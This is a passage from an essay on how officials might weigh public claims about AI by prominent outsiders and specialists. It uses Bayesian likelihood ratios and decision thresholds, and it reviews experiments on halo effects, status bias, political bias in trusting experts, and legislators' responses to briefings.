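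The best reply is that Levy's argument applies mainly to long-running disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which dissenters have had decades to learn how to look like experts. He grants that some track records are easy to read, and says that disputes with such records tend not to last. Claims about AI come with short deadlines more often than claims about the climate do, so a committee that insists on clear wording can soon find out who was right. Unlike ordinary novices, officials can also demand documents, commission a test, or hire an evaluator before a dispute begins. They would still have to choose the evaluator, as Levy could rightly answer. But his own remedy is for institutions to make the signs of reliability more trustworthy, as trade associations and stock exchanges did for buyers and sellers who no longer knew one another, and governments are better placed than most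 institutions to do that.

Goldman's checks can help an official even if they don't settle whom to believe. A check is useful if reliable speakers pass it somewhat more often than unreliable ones do, as long as she changes her estimate only as much as that difference justifies.

### Putting a number on a statement

Bayes' rule tells her how far. Its simplest form uses odds:

*odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio*

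The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies will automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A famous outsider then says it will happen. The official thinks there is a 60% chance he would say this if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false, perhaps because he sometimes talks to people who know. The ratio of those two chances is 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying 0.25 by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

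A policymaker might start by giving a claim a 20% chance of being true. A specialist might be 60% likely to make that claim if it were true, but only 15% likely if it were false. Because she is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true, her word multiplies the policymaker's odds by four, from 1 to 4 to even, which raises the probability to 50%.

| What the official hears | Combined ratio | Her estimate, starting from 20% |
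|---|---|---|
| One outsider says it will happen | 1.5 | 27% |
| One equally informed outsider says it won't | 0.67 | 14% |
| One specialist says it will happen | 4 | 50% |
| Ten independent outsiders say it will happen | about 58 | 94% |
| Ten outsiders repeat one source | 1.5 | 27% |

A speaker's confidence affects the formula only through the two probabilities. If a commentator would predict disaster whatever the evidence, or would always dismiss it, the ratio is 1, and officials can learn nothing from that commentator on this question, however eminent he or she is.

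Nobody has measured these ratios for most public figures, so an official has to guess them. If she can't decide whether the specialist's ratio is 2 or 6, her estimate could be anywhere from 33% to 60%. The arithmetic is still worth doing because she has to consider what the speaker would have said if the claim were false, which people impressed by a famous name easily forget to do.

### Ten speakers or one

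Ten independent outsiders would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 94%, more than one specialist could. But prominent people who talk about AI are rarely independent. The Pope, Senator Schiff and the unnamed congresswoman, for example, all pointed to people inside the field.

Goldman shows why merely repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. Suppose a researcher makes a claim and an actor repeats it. Their combined likelihood ratio is the researcher's ratio multiplied by the actor's. The actor's ratio is the probability that he would agree with her if she was right, divided by the probability that he would agree if she was wrong. If he believes whatever she says, both probabilities are 100% and his ratio is 1. If he repeats only 80% of what she says, his ratio is still 1 as long as he is as likely to repeat her false claims as her true ones. His agreement counts if he has evidence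 of his own, or if he examined her reasons and might have rejected them.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that most people who rely on others use some judgment. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If he checks the answer first, or has good reason to think the classmate is reliable, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he copies blindly, he is no longer the classmate's equal as a reasoner, and Lackey thinks this is enough to explain why his opinion is worthless. She sees no need for a general rule that dependent opinions don't count.

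Barnett replies with an example in which nobody copies anybody. Millions of people have learned to tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. They all look at the same bird and say it is male. They are equally rational and may never have met, but their combined verdicts justify no more than 90% confidence, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted the other verdicts from the first. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, and says that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does hold for a follower who repeats truths and falsehoods equally often, though critics can fairly question how many followers are like that.

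Most cases fall between pure repetition and full independence. If a senator repeats a researcher's warning after his staff have questioned her for a day, his agreement adds a little evidence. Suppose nine such people follow the first outsider, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 once the official has taken account of those who spoke before. Together the ten would raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 47%, compared with 27% if the nine had only repeated the first and 94% if all ten were independent.

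Agreement between habitual opponents can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. In Barnett's example, two people are each right five times out of six. If they are independent and agree, they have about a 96% chance of being right. If they look for reasons to disagree and never make the same mistake, any answer they agree on is certain to be right. Real opponents sometimes share a mistake, but a forecast that both Hinton and Huang accepted would deserve more weight than the same forecast from two of Hinton's admirers.

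People's claims can also be dependent because they rely on the same evidence. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) describe someone who thinks a storm is 50% likely and then hears two friends predict one. The first friend raises the estimate to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if he has read a different weather report, but only to 76% if both have read the same one, because then he only confirms what the report said. Similarly, two analysts who both cite Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of its research make it more certain that Anthropic published the figure, but not that the figure measures anything important.

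Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople tended to miss this kind of redundancy. They also show that the usual Bayesian model is little help to someone who hears only a summary. If an aide reports that "several experts are worried", the official has to guess how much to discount their agreement, because the aide has left out the information she needs to work it out. A useful briefing would say which experts have their own evidence and which got theirs from someone else.

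### The speakers an official never hears

Producers and editors choose which outsiders reach the public. Levy notes that Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers usually don't check an expert's record. They rely on a caption or a line of introduction, and the outlets typically pick people their audiences would trust. An audience member may overlook this selection and treat the expert as if he had been chosen at random.

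Suppose a hundred celebrities have separate sources of information, and each has a 6% chance of issuing a warning if the milestone is coming and a 4% chance if it isn't. Any one celebrity's warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the milestone is coming. But a television producer looking for a worried celebrity among the hundred has a 99.8% chance of finding one if the milestone is coming and a 98.3% chance if it isn't. Seeing a worried celebrity on television should therefore raise the official's estimate only from 20% to about 20.2%.

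If she could ask all hundred, the silent ones would count too. Each silence has a ratio slightly below 1, but many silences together can lower her estimate considerably. Ten warnings and ninety silences would take her to 68%, compared with 94% if she counted only the people who spoke. Four warnings and ninety-six silences would lower her estimate to 14%, because she should have expected more warnings if the milestone were on its way. The same problem affects sceptical claims, since a producer who wants a famous person to call AI a bubble can easily find one. A committee can avoid much of the problem by choosing its witnesses before it knows what they will say.

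### What the speaker stands to gain

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a passenger who tells the driver which exit to take has no reason to lie. The listener can learn less as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's own.

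Suppose the head of an AI company says that her systems will automate research by 2028. Because the claim attracts investors, the official thinks she would be 90% likely to make it if it were true and 75% likely if it were false. That ratio of 1.2 raises the official's estimate only from 20% to 23%, although the executive knows far more than the outsider does. Now suppose she tells investors that the company will *not* manage it. She would rarely say this if success were coming (4%) and would still be reluctant to if it weren't (24%), but the sixfold difference should lower the official's estimate from 20% to about 4%.

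This is why people give extra weight to someone who argues against her own interest. But identifying that interest takes some care. Amodei's warnings both advertise Anthropic's models and invite regulation, and an official who counts only one of these effects will misjudge how surprising the warnings are. Goldman points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to win funding, which could apply to people who study AI's dangers as well as to people who build it. An interest can also be reputational, as it is for a critic who has spent ten years calling AI a fad.

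Speaking against one's interest is evidence of sincerity, but most outsiders are already sincere. An actor who loses film work by criticising AI companies has shown that he means what he says, but he still hasn't seen their test results, so his claims should change a policymaker's estimate only a little. Sincerity matters most when a speaker has good evidence and reasons to distort it.

A speaker can also make her claims more credible by putting something at stake. She risks her reputation if she gives a probability and a date, and she loses sales if she delays a profitable product because she thinks it is dangerous.

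### Arguments, authority and one's own judgment

Some people hold that when a speaker gives his whole argument, his authority becomes redundant, because a good argument is equally good whoever makes it. In Bayesian terms, once the official has taken full account of the argument, the speaker's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If Obama gave her Anthropic's figure, explained how the company had calculated it and showed what followed from it, she could ignore the fact that he is a former president.

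That works only if the official can judge the argument. Goldman, following Hardwig, lists what a novice usually lacks: some of the expert's premises, the skill to see how strongly they support the conclusion, and knowledge of the objections a well-read opponent would raise. Suppose a researcher shows the official a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete and extends the line to 2028. She can check that the line was extended correctly, but she may not know whether the tasks resemble real research or whether someone has already found a flaw in the data. The researcher's endorsement is still some evidence on both points. An outsider who presents the same chart adds little beyond the chart itself, because he can't judge those points any better than she can.

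If authority does still count, the official must decide whether to add the specialist's judgment to her own or replace her own with it. Philosophers call replacement *preemption*. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses it as a way to respond to reliable AI systems, though the debate began with human authorities. The case for preemption rests on track records. If a specialist is right 90% of the time and the official 60%, the official will usually make herself less accurate by overruling the specialist, unless she can tell which cases the specialist gets wrong.

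On the *total evidence* view, which Lange defends, the authority's judgment carries heavy weight but doesn't replace the listener's own reasons. The listener may know something the authority has missed. People whose community has taught them to trust a bad authority also need some reasons of their own to notice that it is bad. Lange would have users defer to a reliable system by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably hasn't considered.

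Well-informed people disagree about forecasts of AI in 2028, so officials have little reason to replace their own estimate with any one specialist's, and even less reason to replace it with an outsider's. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds an official already had by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so she needs to ask where those odds came from. If she got her 20% estimate from an article that quoted the specialist, and then raises it to 50% because the specialist tells her the same thing in person, she has counted one opinion twice.

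### When a changed estimate should change a decision

A higher estimate doesn't by itself justify doing anything. A simple rule is to act when

*probability × avoidable loss > cost of acting*

The avoidable loss is the part of the harm that the action would prevent. Acting becomes worthwhile when the probability of the harm reaches the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss.

Suppose a binding rule on AI research would cost the country $5.5 billion whether or not the milestone arrived, and would prevent $10 billion of losses if it did. The rule is worth its cost only if the probability of the milestone is above 55%. If the official's estimate is 20%, the rule would prevent $2 billion of losses on average. If the outsider's claim raises that estimate to 27%, the average rises to $2.7 billion, which is still less than the rule would cost, so the official should still oppose it.

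She could also hold an inquiry for $5 million and question the specialist with the ratio of 4. If she had never heard the outsider, the inquiry would not help her decide on this rule, because even a warning from the specialist would take her only from 20% to 50%, and she would still oppose the rule. The outsider's weak signal has raised her estimate to 27%, which is far too low to justify the $5.5 billion rule, but the same warning would now take her to 60%. The rule would then prevent $6 billion of losses on average, $500 million more than it costs. The specialist has about a 27% chance of giving that warning, so the outsider's signal makes the inquiry worth roughly $136 million, well above its $5 million cost.

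It did so only because of the official's first estimate. With these numbers, the outsider's word makes the inquiry worthwhile if that estimate was between about 17% and 23%. Below that range, even the outsider and the specialist together couldn't persuade her to support the rule. Above it, she should have held the inquiry even without the outsider's word. He could persuade her to support the rule without an inquiry only if her first estimate was between about 45% and 55%. If he had been repeating the specialist, her final estimate should be 50% instead of 60%, and the inquiry would have changed nothing.

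Sanders and others who favor caution will say that AI could destroy far more than $10 billion. If the rule would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it is worth its cost at any probability above about half of one percent. The official's estimate was above that level long before any prominent outsider spoke, so the outsider's forecast is again irrelevant to her decision. But if the rule has only a 1% chance of preventing the $1 trillion loss, the average avoidable loss is again $10 billion and the threshold is again 55%. An official who believes the stakes are that high should therefore spend less time on who predicted what and more on finding out whether the rule would work.

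## Experiments on status, credentials and trust

To apply Bayes' rule to a witness's claim, an official has to judge how much the witness knows, and fame can distort that judgment. The *halo effect* is the tendency to rate someone's unrelated qualities more highly because of one good quality. *Status bias* is the tendency to judge the same work more favourably because its author is eminent. Researchers have tested students, scientists and the general public for both, and found effects ranging from almost none to very large.

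### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army judges who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, his scores for their intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with his scores for their physique and 0.64 with his scores for their character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.) Across eight judges, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and skill at flying was 0.67. These qualities are unlikely to be so closely related in reality, so each judge had probably formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

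Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations can't prove that liking someone changes how we judge their looks, because people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. So they showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warmly towards his students, and half saw him act coldly, explaining for example that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The same was true of his mannerisms. About half the first group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the second group did. Another 34 students watched the tapes with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the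 same in both, so the difference wasn't simply due to him smiling more in one of them.

Most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his accent and manner had made them like him less. An official could likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that a witness's fame had not affected her own judgment.

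Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone guess that the qualities they know nothing about are good too. In the strong form, their general impression changes how they judge qualities they can observe directly, such as an instructor's accent.

The halo effect has held up fairly well, at least for physical attractiveness. Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, cite research from 11 world regions in which people rated attractive faces as more intelligent and trustworthy. But as their title says, the effect doesn't always appear when people judge students accused of malpractice. *What is beautiful is still good* also supports the effect, but cautions that much of the older evidence came from small studies with few faces.

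A halo can also make ratings more accurate. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* notes that a general impression improves specific ratings when it is a good guide to them. A reputation for careful research may well be a good guide to the quality of a scientist's next paper, while good looks seem to be a poor one. In a study the paper describes, raters expected attractive university students to do better academically, but attractiveness had little to do with their results.

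### A Nobel laureate and his unknown co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's fame changes what experts think of their research. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same institute. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 did. They all read the same text, but some saw only Smith's name on it, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

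For the main comparison, the experimenters used the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had named no author, so the name couldn't influence who agreed to review the paper.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six standard quality questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Reviewers could check that in the text, so the higher marks look like the strong form of the halo effect. Flattery is an unlikely explanation because the authors never learned who the reviewers were. More experienced reviewers, as measured by citations to their own work, were just as susceptible.

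Some of the difference may be reasonable. A reviewer can't recheck every step, and Smith's record is evidence that he did the unchecked steps properly. Nobody knows how good the paper was, so the experiment can't show which group of reviewers judged it more accurately. But the reviewers were specialists who could read the whole paper. If a name can cut their rejection rate by more than half, it could easily sway a legislator who has only a quotation.

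Smith's name also attracted more reviewers. Of the researchers who replied to an invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

The advantage of being famous was more robust than the disadvantage of being unknown. Researchers who agreed to review the paper knowing that it was Inoua's were gentler with it than those who learned his name later. So in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation names the author, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was too small to be statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained large.

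### Famous people and famous universities

A much larger experiment found almost no status bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to political science, to rate the abstract of a paper in their field. The experimenters varied only the author's affiliation, which was a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. The scientists scored the abstract for originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20.

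Changing the university shifted the average total by at most about 0.28 points in either direction. Divided by the typical spread of the scores, the difference was at most 0.11. On this measure, called Cohen's d, 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. Two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, roughly what chance alone would produce. In one of them, political scientists were less willing to accept the abstract for a conference when it came from the prestigious university. The results were much the same among scientists who had noticed the affiliation and among those who worked on similar subjects.

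Nielsen and colleagues also asked whether the scientists would open the full paper or accept it for a selective conference. Their data are compatible with a standardized effect of at most about 0.2 on these yes-or-no questions. The gap between Smith's 23% rejection rate and Inoua's 65% converts to about 1.0 by the usual method, roughly five times as large.

Nielsen and colleagues gave their scientists only a summary and found almost no effect from an author's affiliation, while Huber and colleagues gave theirs a whole paper and found a large effect from a Nobel laureate's name. If names mattered more when readers had less to go on, we would expect the reverse. The strength of the signal explains the difference better. Good and bad researchers work at every kind of university, so an affiliation reveals little about a particular author, whereas a Nobel prize is a judgment on one person's work.

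The stakes may also have mattered. The scientists in the larger experiment knew that their ratings would have no consequences, while Huber and colleagues had reviewers advise a journal on a real submission. Earlier experiments with real submissions had mixed results. Showing reviewers the authors' identities helped abstracts from prestigious American institutions at the American Heart Association's annual meetings, and papers from top universities at a computer-science conference, but an experiment at the *American Economic Review* found no such effect. Nielsen and colleagues add that their scientists had to read the abstract before rating it, so the experiment would not have detected whether some normally skip papers from unknown institutions.

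### What makes people trust an expert

Members of the public seem to weigh credentials sensibly until they learn the expert's politics. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) ran three studies on this in the United States, reported in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*. (Ballantyne is the philosopher who wrote about epistemic trespassing.) They first asked 208 people which of 18 attributes mattered for deciding whether someone is an expert on abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare or investing in stocks. People gave high ratings to personal experience, intelligence, moral character and financial incentives, and somewhat lower ones to formal credentials. They didn't consider an expert's politics very relevant.

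In the second study, 498 people read short biographies of invented experts on the same topics. The experimenters varied seven details independently, so that an expert could be strong in some respects and weak in others. Trust rose by the following amounts, in standard deviations (the typical spread of the trust scores):

| Detail in the biography | Increase in trust |
|---|---|
| Long research on the topic | 0.54 |
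| Relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Citations and awards from other scientists | 0.41 |
| Some personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| Ivy League university | 0.11 |
| Public recognition, such as many social-media followers | 0.09 |

Again, the university hardly affected trust. Popularity affected it even less, which is mildly reassuring about celebrities who talk about AI. But participants had never heard of these experts, and reading that a stranger has many followers isn't the same as listening to an actor they have long admired. For advice on stocks, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics. People may see wealth as proof of skill in business, and some of the best-known commentators on AI are very rich.

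Güngör and colleagues also found a halo effect, which they call "spillover". When a biography mentioned a relevant degree, readers thought the expert had studied the topic for longer and attended a more prestigious university, whatever it said about either. A listener impressed by one real qualification may therefore credit a speaker with others. The experimenters didn't test whether a physics prize leads people to assume knowledge of AI, but *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, an older experiment on first impressions of a lecturer, suggests that audiences can overlook a speaker's field. Participants rated him as a better teacher if the experimenters had described him as warm, but introducing him as a professor of social psychology or of physical education made no difference.

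For their third study, Güngör and colleagues invented a researcher who had written a bestseller on abortion, and showed 1,776 people his or her biography. In one version, the researcher had studied medicine and worked on the subject ever since. In another, the researcher had studied mechanical engineering, spent ten years at a consulting firm and taken up the subject only three years before the book. The biography also described the researcher as pro-life or pro-choice, or gave no view. Of all the people described in these experiments, the engineer comes closest to being a prominent outsider.

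Participants still trusted the medical researcher more than the engineer, other things being equal. But agreement mattered more, accounting for roughly 20% of the variation in trust, compared with 7.5% for expertise. On a seven-point scale, an engineer who shared the participant's view averaged 5.05, while a medical researcher who opposed it averaged 4.01. A medical researcher whose view participants didn't know averaged 4.92, so agreement fully made up for the engineer's lack of qualifications. The bias was about equally strong on both sides of the abortion debate.

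People who shared the engineer's view on abortion also tended to think that an engineering degree was more relevant to the issue. This effect was much smaller than the effect of agreement on trust, but it means that asking people whether a speaker is qualified won't fully remove the bias. Someone who already expects AI to be catastrophic may sincerely find Hinton's credentials more relevant than Huang's, and someone who expects the opposite may rank them the other way round.

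### Advisers who share one's politics

People can even prefer politically like-minded advisers on subjects that have nothing to do with politics. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". There was no rule for telling them apart, though participants thought they could learn one by trial and error. Between shapes, they answered political questions. They also saw the answers of four advisers, which were computer programs presented as earlier participants. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions, and two on only 20%. In each pair, one adviser sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other got half right, no better than guessing.

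Participants then sorted more shapes for a possible bonus, and each time they could choose which of two advisers to hear from. Without any preference, they would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time. The table gives results for the first experiment (97 people) and then the second (101 people).

| Adviser | Share of choices | Rated competence at shapes (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% correct | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
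| Like-minded, guessing | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Opposed, 80% correct | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Opposed, guessing | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate opponent. They also chose to hear from the guesser more often than from the opponent, but in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants also had fairly little evidence about each adviser. They saw each one sort only 20 shapes, and had to notice that one got about 16 right and another about 10 while keeping track of the advisers' politics. The experimenters kept only participants who could say which advisers were more similar to them, which excluded many who hadn't paid attention to the politics. Still, 20 scored answers are more than most public figures have given about AI. If people misread a record of that length, they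 could more easily misread a shorter and vaguer one.

The bias did less harm once participants had chosen an adviser. They changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 52% in the second when the accurate opponent disagreed with them, compared with 57% and 45% when the like-minded guesser did. A committee would therefore have most reason to worry about political bias when it chooses its witnesses.

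### When someone objects

Officials often hear a specialist's claim together with an objection from someone else, as when Huang dismisses one of Hinton's warnings. van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, studied how much the objector's background matters. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim in their own field and another person called it debatable. The claims were politically neutral, such as one about how high a species of swift flies on moonlit nights. The experimenters varied whether the objector worked in the relevant field, such as evolutionary ecology, or a different one, such as microbiology. They also varied whether the objector had a stake in the matter, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Each objector had the same title, such as professor,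 in every version.

The first experiment used 105 Australian psychology students, the second 110 people from 22 countries and the third 105 Australians. In all three, participants trusted the original scientist more when the objector came from the wrong field. The effects were 0.39, 0.26 and 0.27 in standard units, or 0.5 to 0.7 points on the eleven-point scale. Only participants who did well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning made this distinction when judging the original scientist.

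An objector's vested interest mattered less. It slightly raised the students' trust in the original scientist, but had no detectable effect on that trust in the other two experiments. Participants in the third experiment trusted an objector with a stake less (3.96 versus 4.95), but did not trust the original scientist detectably more. These results are somewhat at odds with Güngör and colleagues' finding that people said financial incentives were among the most relevant attributes. This may be partly because readers noticed the objector's field more reliably than the stake. The students' teachers may also have trained them to look for conflicts of interest.

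Every article contained an objection, so the experiments can't show how much an unqualified objector damages trust compared with no objector. That is what an official would most like to know when a celebrity contradicts a researcher.

### From these experiments to claims about AI

The participants who read about swifts had no side to take, so the objector's field had a modest but consistent effect. Most people already had a side on abortion, and that mattered more to them than the researcher's qualifications. Claims about AI probably fall in between. Speakers often combine predictions, such as how quickly a model's coding skills will improve, with moral questions, such as whether to ban superintelligence. With Obama urging Democrats to campaign on AI and Trump dismissing its critics, party loyalty may matter more in future. If it does, voters and officials will probably overrate the expertise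 of people on their own side, whether those people are alarmed about AI or sceptical of the danger.

None of these experiments involved a famous outsider forecasting AI capabilities. Smith was writing about finance, which is close to the economics for which he won his prize, so the reviewers had better reason to trust him than a committee has to trust a film director on AI. Listeners might therefore discount the director, or they might let his fame in one field carry over to the other. Nobody can yet check a forecast the way they can check a finished paper, which leaves more room for the weak form of the halo effect, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge with a general impression. But that is a guess, and officials can't put any of the measured effects directly into a likelihood ratio.

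Trusting someone is also different from making policy. Participants who gave the engineer 5.05 out of 7 didn't have to vote, spend money or defend their choice to an opponent. A legislator has staff who can check a claim and rivals who will attack it. This may correct some of her bias, but may also worsen it if her staff and voters share her politics. Experiments with actual legislators better reflect her situation.

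The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment were advising on a real decision, and Smith's name still affected their judgment despite their training and access to the full text. The experimenters recommend that journals hide authors' names from reviewers. A committee's staff could do something similar with written evidence by reading a forecast and its reasons without the name, writing down how convincing they find it, and only then looking up who wrote it. They could still give the author's record some weight, but they would be able to see how much of their confidence came from the name.

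## Experiments on lawmakers and on public warnings about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether a story or expert information would do more to get legislators' attention. The two Purdue University researchers prepared six versions of an email about AI and assigned them at random to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. A think tank sent the emails in late 2021.

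Some legislators got an email with a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others got neutral facts with links to fact sheets. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails stressed economic competition and others stressed ethics.

The researchers measured engagement by recording whether anyone clicked through to the fact sheet or story, signed up for a webinar that December, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher for expert information and 34% higher for stories, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Schiff and Schiff also report that legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in economics.

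These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded, about 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to a story. A click is weak evidence of a legislator's interest, since it takes a second and an aide may have done it. Opening an email is even weaker evidence, because legislators often have to open a message to find out that they don't want it. Attending a webinar shows some interest, but it doesn't take money or committee time from other issues. The experiment also can't show whether the speaker matters, since the same think tank sent every version.

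A team at Penn State did vary the speaker's connection to the story, in five randomised trials on substance use (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). The team sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails per trial to federal and state policymakers already active on the subject. The US National Science Foundation and a Penn State research consortium funded the work. Policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. When the sender told someone else's story, policymakers clicked less often than when there was no story. The Schiffs' stories were also about other people and worked well, so this pattern may not hold for every subject. But if policymakers do respond to first-hand experience, that would help an actor talking about addiction in his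 family but not one talking about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

### Briefings and the colleagues who pass them on

Adam Zelizer measured something closer to a decision, which was whether legislators cosponsored bills. As a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, drew four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and gave each legislator a short written report and about 15 minutes of discussion. In Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by 60% over the usual rate. But Zelizer says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he had to talk to 20 legislators to win one cosponsor.

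One briefing criticised a bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. They were therefore responding to what Zelizer told them, not just to the attention they received. But the favourable briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support the bills, so giving everyone the same facts widened the gap between the two sides. A briefing on AI could widen the gap in the same way, especially if, like Sanders's, it draws mainly people who already care about the risk.

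Cosponsoring a bill is a public commitment, but it demands very little of a legislator. One of the bills would have helped student military officers, whose extra courses used up their scholarships before they could graduate. Its aims were popular, but it failed because the state would have had to find perhaps half a million dollars.

In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment to see whether information spreads. Legislators there shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room and talked all day. Briefing one legislator also made the office mate more likely to cosponsor, with an effect about 60% as large as that of a direct briefing. Political scientists call this *cue-taking*: a legislator who doesn't know a subject follows a colleague who does. Legislators had told an earlier researcher that they did this more than half the time, and Zelizer's results suggest that they weren't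 exaggerating, at least about obscure, uncontroversial bills. He expects less cue-taking on prominent and contested issues, and AI has become one.

Christian Fong found a similar pattern in the US Congress. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this removed a fair share of their remaining disagreements. Fong, who discusses the study in the same Niskanen Center interview, takes this as a sign that legislators follow colleagues who have become better informed. The study was observational, but it suggests that a well-briefed committee member may influence more votes on AI than a famous witness whom most members never hear.

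Cue-taking may also lead legislators to count the same evidence twice. Across his studies, Zelizer (2018) found in *Legislating while Learning* that legislators seemed to respond to repeated messages, and that a briefing combined with a colleague's cue raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. The colleague had often heard the same briefing, so the cue may not have been separate evidence. A more favorable explanation is that discussing a bill helped legislators understand it.

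The second study also comes closest to testing whether it matters who gives the briefing. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) gives separate estimates for "staff" and "advocate" briefings. In the raw comparison, staff briefings raised cosponsorship by 16.7 percentage points and advocate briefings by 1.4. After he adjusted for differences between the bills and between the legislators, the estimates fell to 4.4 and 0.7 points, each with a standard error of nearly 4 points. The gap between them could easily be due to chance, and neither label indicates whether the briefer was famous.

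### Research findings and anecdotes

Officials seem to change their minds when researchers show them solid evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would please Republicans and others Democrats. Policymakers shifted their views towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published results almost perfectly reproducible.

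The quality of the evidence also matters. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues, describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials. Each official read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies, among them rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence came from a single small study or an anecdote, such as a news story about one cash-assistance programme in Birmingham, Alabama, and hardly changed support. The officials had volunteered for an online survey, so they may be unusually interested in research.

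Stories did as well as facts in the Schiffs' experiment but much worse in Bergan's, probably because the Schiffs measured attention and Bergan measured support. A story may get an official to open the fact sheet without changing her mind about the policy. If so, the greater danger of a celebrity's warning about AI is that it will determine which fact sheets officials read, rather than that they will believe it outright.

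Lee's and Bergan's results are harder to apply to AI forecasts, because the officials they studied saw findings from research on existing policies. Nobody can run several large studies of what AI will do in 2028, and an official used to judging evidence by its sample size may not know how to recognize a strong forecast.

### Celebrities before Congress

In 2014 the comedian Seth Rogen testified to a Senate subcommittee about a relative's Alzheimer's disease, and only two senators attended. Atkinson and DeWitt (2017), in *Snubbing Seth Rogen*, collected attendance records from 20 years of congressional hearings and found that celebrity witnesses had little effect on how many members came.

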